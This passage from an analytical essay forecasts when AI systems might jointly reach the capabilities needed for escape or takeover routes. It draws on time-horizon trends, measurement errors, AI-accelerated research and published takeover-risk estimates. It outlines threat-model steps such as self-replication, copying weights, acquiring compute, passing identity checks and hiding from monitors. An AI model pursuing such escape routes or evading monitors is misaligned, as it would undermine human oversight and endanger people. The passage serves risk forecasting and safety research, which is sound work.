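| Judgement | METR, November 2026 | staff ratings | none | none | – |

Two horizons in the table are comparable only if they use the same success rate. A reasonable but weak first guess is that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" and said METR had too few tasks to fit a more flexible curve. A re-analysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten.

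Doubling times are easier to compare across success rates. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, and AISI originally estimated a doubling time of 8 months for both. So if a route needs 80% reliability and only a 50% trend exists, forecasters can use the same doubling time and mainly need to estimate the starting level.

Projecting these trends forward is harder. The same re-analysis fitted four different curves to METR's software data, and they fit about equally well but give very different forecasts. Other domains have data on fewer models over shorter periods, so telling such curves apart should be even harder there.

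### Abilities without a time horizon

Measuring a time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. In its 2025 comparison, METR therefore dropped a domain if, for more than half the models, doubling task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. On METR's own software tasks, doubling task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

A time horizon based on video length is a poor measure of how well a model answers questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of half an hour to an hour. Extending that slow decline would give a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. Price doesn't work as a scale of difficulty either, since METR found that the price of a paid freelance coding job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

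Persuasion probably has the same problem, because persuading someone in one minute can be harder than persuading them in an hour. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic instead scored how well models could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. These results rank the three models but don't show how far any of them is from a dangerous level.

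AISI's RepliBench tests separate steps of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power, copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and staying active on new machines. The result is the number of task groups a model can pass. Google's situational awareness score for Gemini 3 Pro is also a count, three challenges out of eleven.

Counts like these are hard to extrapolate. They can't keep doubling, because they can't exceed the number of challenges. The next three challenges may be much harder than the last three. Lewis (2026) argues more generally in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size like the degrees on a thermometer. The counts are also so small that they leave the true pass rate very uncertain. Three passes out of eleven are compatible with a rate anywhere from 6% to 61%.

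Forecasters can still get a rough date from a pass rate if they are willing to borrow a slope from elsewhere. The trick is to work with the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which has no ceiling:

doublings left = (log-odds at the threshold − log-odds now) ÷ 0.6

On METR's software tasks, each doubling of a model's time horizon raises its log-odds of success on a given task by about 0.6 on average. If the threshold for situational awareness is passing 80% of challenges like Google's, a model that now passes 3 out of 11 needs to raise its log-odds by 2.4. At that rate, this takes about four doublings, or 16 to 32 months if the horizon doubles every 4 to 8 months. If the model's true success rate is now 61%, it takes only 6 to 13 months, and if it is 6%, it takes 28 to 55 months.

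A range of 6 to 55 months is too wide to be much use on its own, and nobody has shown that situational awareness improves at the same pace as software skill. But using the range is better than leaving situational awareness out of the forecast, which would mean assuming that AI already has it.

It can also help to split an ability such as self-replication into parts. Installing a model on a rented server is ordinary software work, so a forecaster can use the software trend for it. Task length isn't a useful measure for passing an identity check, so the forecaster has to estimate directly how likely AI is to manage that by each date. The date for self-replication is the later of the two parts' dates.

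### How measurement errors become date errors

The earlier rule, that a twofold error in the present horizon moves the crossing date by one doubling time, extends to an error of any size:

error in months = doubling time × log2(factor)

Tesla's driving software has a doubling time of 20 months, so changing its horizon by a factor of 2.3 would move the crossing date by two years. The next table applies the formula to several published estimates of measurement error, using doubling times of 3.6 months (the latest for software) and 8 months.

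| Possible error in the horizon | Factor | Shift at 3.6 months | Shift at 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A systematic error as large as the spread between people | 2.3 either way | 4.3 months either way | 9.6 months either way |
| Ignoring people's failed attempts | 1.28 to 1.47 too low | 1.3 to 2.0 months earlier | 2.8 to 4.4 months earlier |
| Noise in the human times | 1.4 too high (a 30% cut) | 1.9 months later | 4.1 months later |
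| The same noise, at the top of METR's range | 2.5 too high (a 60% cut) | 4.8 months later | 10.6 months later |
| Too small a token budget, as in Lyptus's rerun | 3.4 too low | 6.3 months earlier | 14.1 months earlier |

The first two rows come from ErnestScribbler, who found that METR's horizons rise by 28% to 47% if the human time for a task accounts for failed attempts. The increase makes sense because the average time of the experts who succeed understates the difficulty of a task that half the experts fail. The next two rows come from a March 2026 note in which METR estimated that correcting for noise in the human times could cut the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

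Some of these corrections partly cancel, because counting failed attempts makes horizons longer and correcting for noise makes them shorter. Forecasters who apply only one may get a less accurate estimate than if they had applied neither.

A 10% error in the doubling time, the upper limit in ErnestScribbler's re-analysis, affects a forecast less than a 2.3-fold error in the level of the horizon until a capability has 12 doublings to go. Twelve doublings increase the horizon roughly 4,000-fold. But AISI's estimated doubling time for hacking fell by 41% in three months, and a change that large matters as much as the 2.3-fold error when a capability has only about three doublings to go.

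Errors in different domains can also go in the same direction. METR, AISI and Lyptus all measure a task's difficulty by the time hired experts need, and METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long a professional would take on familiar work. If that is true of all three, each horizon is too long and each crossing date too early, so averaging across domains won't remove the error. It cancels only if the forecaster sets the threshold on the same scale, for example by choosing a particular hacking task from the test and asking when AI will manage tasks as hard as that one.

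Converting errors into months also assumes that every doubling of human time is an equal step for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, and a domain whose horizon is passing through it can appear to be improving much faster than it is.

If a time horizon grows from 2 minutes to 30 in a year, it has doubled 3.9 times. The doubling time appears to be about 3 months, and a forecaster would expect the horizon to reach 8 hours in another 12 months. But if going from 2 to 30 minutes is only as hard as one and a half ordinary doublings, the real pace is one doubling every 8 months, and the four doublings from 30 minutes to 8 hours take 32 months.

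The time horizon for computer use was about 2 minutes in 2025, at the start of this stretch. If computer-use tasks behave like software tasks, the horizon may have risen quickly since then and could slow down once it passes half an hour. But Nguyen and Fithian studied only METR's tasks, so the same pattern may not hold for computer use. They recommend plotting how hard each task is for AI against how long it takes people, especially for new tests and longer tasks. For computer use, that plot would show whether a fast doubling time is likely to last.

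## How far a single headline trend can misdate arrival

Forecasters often let the software trend stand for AI progress in general, because it has the longest and best-measured record. They extend this headline trend to a level that looks dangerous and treat the resulting date as the start of the danger. The headline error is the distance between that date and the joint date:

headline error = headline trend's crossing date − joint date

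A negative error means the headline date is too early, and a positive one means it is too late. The error combines two quantities:

headline error = error in the software forecast − wait for the lagging capability

The software forecast can be too early or too late, because the forecaster may choose the wrong threshold or the trend may change speed. There may also be a wait between software crossing its threshold and the last capability crossing its threshold. This wait can't be negative on a route that needs software, so leaving it out can only make the headline date too early.

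The table returns to the example in which software crosses in month 8, hacking in month 10 and judgement in month 32.

| Software forecast | What the route needs | Headline date | Joint date | Headline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours, doubling every 4 months | all three | 8 | 32 | −24 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | all three | 23 | 32 | −9 |
| 40,000 hours (20 working years) | all three | 40 | 32 | +8 |
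| 160 hours, with an outdated doubling time of 7 months | software and hacking | 14 | 10 | +4 |

A forecaster can try to account for abilities nobody charts by setting a higher threshold for software ability. In this example, a threshold of about 10,000 hours happens to give the right date. But if software ability began doubling every 2 months, the forecast date would move to month 16, even though judgement would still arrive in month 32.

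### Test scores and real research work

OpenAI tracks how often AI agents succeed at tasks its own researchers give them, and published results in November in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%.

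METR's tests would suggest much higher rates. On METR's success curve, with β set to 1, an AI with a 40-hour time horizon should complete a three-hour task 93% of the time. Some of OpenAI's tasks may have gone to weaker models, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

OpenAI's figures give a rough time horizon for real research work. If the two groups of tasks take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoint of each range), a logistic curve through the success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about 5 months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve.

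Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizons are far below the task lengths in the data. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October. If researchers learned which tasks agents could handle, success would have risen even without better models.

Success also varied widely between kinds of task. In *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks involving complex inference code, which runs a trained model. At the 0.6 log-odds per doubling used earlier, the difference equals about four doublings, or 14 months at the latest software pace. Inference code is itself software, so a single trend hides large differences even within programming.

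A September report from OpenAI with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), suggests what agents lacked. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with the low success rates because the intern works under human direction.

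### Naam's comparison

Author and investor Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's chart with OpenAI's data and with internal figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam estimated each model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

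Naam then estimated that the most advanced models had a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 12 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is reasonably close to the 16 minutes from the rough curve above.

The next table converts the ratios into waiting times, using the formula for measurement errors.

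| Comparison at 80% success | Ratio | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 8 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, OpenAI | 33 | 18 months | 40 months |
| Same model, Google | 41 | 19 months | 43 months |
| Most advanced models, OpenAI | 133 | 25 months | 56 months |
| Most advanced models, Google | 177 | 27 months | 60 months |

The wait depends on how quickly the horizon for real work doubles, since that horizon has to catch up. At the 5-month doubling time estimated above for OpenAI's 50% horizon, a ratio of 33 means a wait of about 25 months. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extensions of METR's chart implied. If that continues, the wait will be longer.

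### Objections to the comparison

Naam's article lists three objections from critics, one of which is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure. METR's own results provide a check. A 40-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to about 8 hours at 80%, assuming the five-to-one ratio between the two still holds. That is less than a third of Naam's 26.7 hours but 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. A different index might therefore remove the largest ratios but would probably leave one of about 33.

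Another objection is that some of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible. Test designers can remove broken tasks, but a busy researcher may ask for an analysis that the data can't support. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 34 minutes instead of 16, which is only about one doubling. If a quarter were impossible, the horizon would be about an hour. A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, and even this would account for less than two of them.

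Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam replies that Anthropic has not published comparable data, and that it made METR remove the most compelling evidence from an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

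A lead for Anthropic wouldn't close the gap between tests and real work at OpenAI and Google. Anthropic would need to be five doublings ahead of OpenAI on real work to offset a ratio of 33, which seems very unlikely. But a lead of one or two doublings is possible and would bring the joint date forward, since that date depends on the most capable system anywhere.

A bigger problem is that METR and OpenAI may measure human time differently. METR times hired engineers who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may reflect how long the task would take someone who knows the project well. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites a small comparison from METR's paper in which engineers who maintained a codebase finished tasks on it 5 to 18 times faster than the hired engineers.

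Witkin uses this comparison to argue that METR's horizons are inflated. But it also suggests that work that takes an insider 12 minutes could take a newcomer between 1 and 3.6 hours, which would shrink the ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7.

The effect on the headline error is large. Suppose a route to escape requires an AI to succeed half the time at research work like OpenAI's that would take a newcomer 160 hours. The headline trend reaches that level in late June 2027. The table shows when the real-work horizon would reach it, starting from 2.2 hours in October 2026 and doubling every 5 months.

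| How much faster insiders are | Threshold in insiders' time | Real-work date | Headline error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faster | 160 hours | May 2029 | −22 months |
| 5 times | 32 hours | May 2028 | −11 months |
| 18 times | 9 hours | August 2027 | −2 months |

The headline date is too early in every row, but the error could be anywhere from two months to nearly two years. Narrowing that range would require timing insiders and newcomers on the same sample of delegated tasks. The gap matters less for steps that resemble METR's tests, such as break-ins.

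### When the headline date comes too late

The headline trend can also speed up after a forecaster has extrapolated from it. After METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra called the January forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026 much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by then.

Cotra gave more weight to the tasks Opus 4.6 solved than to the 12-hour estimate. METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. But the confidence interval around the 12 hours spans about 13 months of progress at the latest pace, so the apparent jump could easily have been noise.

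By November the horizon was about 40 hours, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among the models at that level. At the latest pace, the horizon would have passed 24 hours around the start of September, so the January forecast was about four months too late. The horizon will be about 52 hours at the end of December and would pass 100 hours in about April 2027, so the March guess looks three or four months too early.

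A steady trend from the five-hour model in December 2025 to 40 hours in November would have reached about 7 hours in February. That is close to METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 without the public tasks, so the 12-hour estimate was probably too high. But Cotra warned that METR might struggle to build tasks long enough to measure horizons at the end of the year, so the true November figure may have been above 40 hours.

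The speed-up moved the forecast dates for higher thresholds more than a year earlier. In December 2025, a 160-hour threshold was five doublings above the five-hour horizon. With the long-run doubling time of seven months, the formula gave a crossing date of November 2028. With the latest doubling time, it gives June 2027, which is 17 months earlier.

Forecasters have also expected progress too early. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) described reasonable arguments for a burst of progress that might have brought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of little more than two hours. The doubling time had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 days in 2025, but an eight-hour horizon arrived several months later.

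The headline date can also be too late because the software threshold is too high. Cotra points out that few projects are a single long task. A team usually breaks a month's work into pieces, and agents could do the same. If this worked perfectly, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. A forecast that required a 2,000-hour horizon would then be about 17 months too late at the latest pace of growth.

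Cotra thinks dividing a six-month project into shorter tasks probably won't work completely, because the dividing might itself be a two-month task. Even so, a two-month horizon arrives about six months before a six-month one. That gap matters for escape routes that involve long projects, such as setting up a network of servers, if the system can run many copies of itself.

### A curve that levels off

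Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's trend might soon slow down. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out almost exponential and then levels off. The sigmoid's mean squared error was about a twelfth of the error of METR's exponential. Its inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

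METR's later measurements rule this curve out. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to it must level off below twice that, or about 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 had a measured horizon of about five hours in December 2025, and the November 2026 horizon is almost nine times the ceiling, a gap too large for measurement error to plausibly explain.

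The sigmoid's good fit was misleading partly because Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its curve to their logarithms, so comparing errors in the horizons favours the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they measured the errors on the same data they used for fitting. METR also cautions that the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously.

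Ge and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate model that multiplies two sigmoids, one for a language model's basic ability and one for its reasoning. The inflection points were November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The fitted curve stayed close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off.

The model's forecasts have also been poor so far. Extending the seven-month trend from GPT-5 gives a horizon of just under 7 hours in July 2026, while working backwards from 40 hours in November at the reported pace gives about 16 hours for the same month. Both estimates are rough, but the horizon was probably already well above the model's forecast, and METR's November update shows no sign of levelling off.

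Their broader argument could still be right. They prove that when the effects of several technologies multiply together and each improves along its own sigmoid, total progress can look exponential until the last one levels off. Extending METR's trend therefore assumes that a new breakthrough will arrive whenever the gains from an old one run out. Reasoning models are one such breakthrough, but nobody can guarantee another.

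If progress leveled off, the headline date would be too early, perhaps by years. The headline error might change less, because a lack of breakthroughs would probably delay the other abilities too. If every crossing date moved by the same amount, the headline error would stay the same even though both dates were wrong.

### When the headline trend is good enough

The best argument for the headline trend is that no other ability has nearly as good a record. METR's data go back to 2019, and the estimated doubling time held up under every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticised how METR estimates horizons, did not dispute the exponential growth. METR fits the horizons without using release dates, so its method does not build in the exponential.

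Witkin disagrees, arguing that METR's errors may distort the slope as well as the level. Knowing a codebase might save a lot of time on long tasks but little on short ones. Suppose experience cuts a 10-hour task to 2 hours and a 10-minute task to 5 minutes. The range between them shrinks from 5.9 doublings to 4.6, so an apparent doubling time of 4 months would really be about 5.2 months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger engineers took the harder tasks. If they did, correcting for it would shorten the doubling time.

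Other capabilities have tended to improve alongside software skills, as the hacking horizons and correlated benchmark scores suggest. Newsroom America reports that the main open question about METR's update is how much of the progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. If much of it does, the headline trend is informative even about abilities it doesn't measure.

The headline date can be a better forecast than a direct forecast of the lagging capability, even if it is biased, when the direct forecast is much less precise. Suppose the headline date is 12 months too early on average, with a standard deviation of 4 months, and the direct forecast is right on average, with a standard deviation of 15 months. The typical error (root mean square) is then 12.6 months for the headline date and 15 months for the direct forecast. A forecaster who knew about the bias could add 12 months to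 the headline date and reduce the typical error to 4 months.

That correction works only if both abilities have the same doubling time, so that the wait for the lagging one stays constant. In November 2026, METR's 40-hour software horizon was about 18 times the rough 2.2-hour horizon for OpenAI's research tasks. If the software horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months and the research horizon every 5 months, the ratio will be about 34 a year later. A correction that is right for a nearby threshold will then be too small for a distant one.

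The headline trend should date the full set of capabilities well if the other abilities are already past their thresholds or improve as fast as software, and if the forecaster sets the software threshold using the kind of work the escape route involves. The date is also more reliable if that threshold is only a few doublings away, because the trend has less time to change. A route that needs only software and hacking comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. If a route also needs judgement, forecasters can't yet say how many months to add to the headline date, because nobody has measured a doubling time for judgement.

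## When progress in one capability speeds up the others

All the forecasts so far extend each capability's trend independently of the others. Those trends could become linked, because a system that is good at AI research can help build a successor with the capabilities it lacks. The past trend of a lagging capability would then be a poor guide to when it reaches its threshold.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an AI skilled only at making AI systems, including itself, more intelligent could use that skill to gain five others: strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom called the six skills "superpowers" and named the first one "intelligence amplification."

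People who hold this view today usually apply it to AI companies rather than to a single system. They expect AI systems to do a growing share of the companies' research, so that each generation speeds up work on the next. This much faster research would then produce a missing ability sooner.

### What faster research does to the joint date

In the three-capability example, software crosses its threshold in month 8, hacking in month 10 and judgement, the lagging capability, in month 32. Suppose AI systems are good enough at software by month 8 to speed up AI research, and every doubling time halves from then on. The judgement horizon is then 1 hour, three doublings short of its threshold. Each doubling now takes 4 months instead of 8, so judgement crosses in month 20 and the route opens a year early.

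If only abilities with checkable results speed up, hacking reaches its threshold in month 9, but judgement still takes until month 32, so the joint date doesn't move.

The truth could lie in between. The table shows when the route opens if AI progress speeds up from month 8 and some or all of the extra pace reaches judgement. (If half of a twofold speed-up reaches judgement, it improves 1.5 times as fast as before.)

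| Speed-up in AI progress | None reaches judgement | Half reaches judgement | All reaches judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | month 32 | month 29 | month 26 |
| 2 times | month 32 | month 24 | month 20 |
| 3 times | month 32 | month 20 | month 16 |

A forecaster who is certain of a threefold speed-up but doesn't know whether it will extend to judgement can only say that AI will have all the required capabilities sometime between months 16 and 32.

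If all the capabilities speed up equally, the same system arrives sooner. Hacking would still be at about 840 hours when judgement crossed its threshold. But people would have less time to prepare, because the period in which only judgement is missing would shrink from 22 months to 11.

An uneven speed-up would leave the system far stronger in some skills than in others. By month 32, the software horizon would be about 655,000 hours, or more than 300 working years. That number isn't meant literally, but a system so strong in other skills might manage with weaker judgement. The route could then open before month 32, even though progress in judgement had not sped up.

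### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that they relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

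The main public evidence is a combined capability score called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR found that Anthropic appeared to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years to October 2025 (quoted in Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

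The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or statistical assumptions. Other reasonable analyses gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

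METR also had to decide whether progress had sped up or had simply jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger thezvi of an earlier section, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the scores of unreleased models make a single jump much harder to defend. On public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off step and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. This matters for forecasting because a single jump brings every crossing date forward by the same fixed amount, while a faster trend brings distant dates forward more than near ones.

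Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times that pace would not have surprised them.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present speed-up, and that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Progress can speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI traced the acceleration it found in April to reasoning models, which human researchers developed. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

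The 80% is hard to check from outside because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic's stated aim was to take out confidential details that could help rival developers move faster. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could say where a redaction mattered but could not reveal the redacted content.

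Outsiders can therefore dispute the doubling, since the AECI analysis is public, but they have to take the 80% largely on trust. One reason to trust it is that, according to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration. One reason for doubt is that METR depends on companies for this kind of access, and it acknowledged that it could lose some of it by criticising redactions.

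The exact speed-up matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Its public risk report in August put the speed-up below two. Using the private version, METR worked out that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

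### How much faster the researchers must be working

Doubling overall AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. AI progress comes from more training computing power and from better methods, so if computing power is still growing at the same rate, better methods must be arriving about 2 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress.

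Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so their labour is only one input to better methods. Cotra uses a simple formula in which labour and experiments matter equally:

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power fixed, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so sustaining the pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

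Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, estimating that the best internal model sped up their own work about 12 times on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as before 2025, but said in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, finds that standard economic models still imply that coding agents alone more than double researchers' speed, provided that the new code is as good as the old.

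This would matter little to the example if the speed-up stayed at a factor of two. Cotra worries more that the speed-up will compound, because faster research produces better AI researchers. If AI progress doubled its pace in month 8 and the pace then doubled again every year, judgement would cross its threshold in month 17, three months earlier than with a single doubling. The difference would be much larger for a capability that still needed ten doublings.

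### The forecasts that followed

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" sometime in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

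This was a large change. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group member who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. The group calculated that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, or about 80% of a doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

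In the same month, Paul Christiano forecast the risk of takeover itself. Christiano, who once argued against Yudkowsky that progress would be gradual, heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit, and recently joined OpenAI's board. He puts the one-year risk at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Over three years, he puts it near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

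Christiano also gave a forecast closer to a joint date. According to Patel's summary of the podcast interview in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if present trends continue without slowing. If a takeover within the year requires such a system, and the two figures rest on the same assumptions, his implied estimate is that a system able to take over in that time would do so about 30% of the time. The remaining 70% covers systems that behave well, that people manage to contain, or that arrive too late in the year to act.

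These forecasts do not independently confirm METR's result. Lifland and colleagues call the METR report their biggest source of evidence, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) presents both their update and Christiano's as reactions to it. If METR overestimates the share of the speed-up that comes from AI, several prominent forecasts are probably too early for the same reason.

Mowshowitz, who also expects fast progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical. In a November debate hosted by Patel (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

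### Computing power and the weakest input

The main argument against compounding comes from economics. When production needs several inputs that can't easily replace one another, adding more of one soon stops helping, and output depends on whichever input is scarcest. AI could supply almost unlimited research labour but not chips, and adding researchers wouldn't shorten a training experiment that takes three weeks to run.

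Cotra's formula assumes that labour can replace computing power fairly well, so output keeps rising as labour does. The economists' argument assumes that it can't. A standard formula for that case is:

research output = 1 ÷ (w ÷ labour + (1 − w) ÷ computing power)

Labour and computing power both start at 1, and w is the weight of labour. If computing power stays at 1, output can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − w), which is 2 when the weights are equal and 3 when labour has two thirds of the weight.

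| Research labour | Cotra's formula | Ceiling of 3 | Ceiling of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 3 | 2 |

Tom Davidson, who has studied how quickly AI could take off, described this view in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. In its extreme version, he said, progress could reach at most two or three times its old pace. Davidson thought nobody could know whether the view was right, because there had been few cases in which a scientific field's labour increased hugely while its other inputs stayed the same and someone measured the effect accurately.

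Anthropic may now be a partial test of the economists' argument. If better methods are arriving 2 to 3 times as fast, as Cotra calculates, a ceiling of 2 looks too low, but a ceiling of 3 fits the evidence. Under a ceiling of 3, overall AI progress would settle at roughly double its old pace, which is about METR's current estimate. That would rule out an explosion, but it wouldn't restore the old joint date, because if a lasting doubling extended to judgement, the route would still open in month 20. The economists' argument is therefore a much better objection to forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 than to the claim that a lagging capability may arrive ahead of its trend.

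Davidson also said in his talk that progress can accelerate despite diminishing returns, as long as each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice the effort of the last. Suppose one AI researcher needs three months to write the three papers that double its efficiency, so that two copies can then run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish it in two months and progress accelerates. If it takes eight papers, they need four months and progress slows. Epoch AI's data on image-recognition software suggested that each doubling takes slightly less than twice the effort, but that is too close to the threshold, and image recognition is too narrow a field, to settle the question.

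Another objection is that developers must retrain a model from scratch to use new methods, which takes months. Davidson answers that a company with a 10,000-fold improvement in its software could train for one month instead of three and give up only a factor of three of that gain.

Davidson considered the time and computing power that experiments need the strongest objection, but not a decisive one. Many improvements, such as better prompting, better tools and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), needed little computing power in 2023. That reply is probably weaker now, since developers spend far more computing power on reinforcement learning than they did then. Abundant AI labour can also worsen the shortage of computing power by letting researchers run more experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip ideas that took a day or two to implement and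 now try far more of them.

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR looked for such limits and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, which would otherwise be the best available reply to the economists.

### Whether the speed-up reaches the missing ability

Even if research keeps accelerating, the gains may go mostly to abilities that are already ahead. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and METR warned that messier work might not have sped up as much. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing benchmarks mainly test software engineering, and not how well AI systems think of research ideas or choose between them. They also suspect that automation will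 speed up safety research less than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. Judgement and hiding from a monitor are also hard to measure, since a test of either can easily reward the wrong thing.

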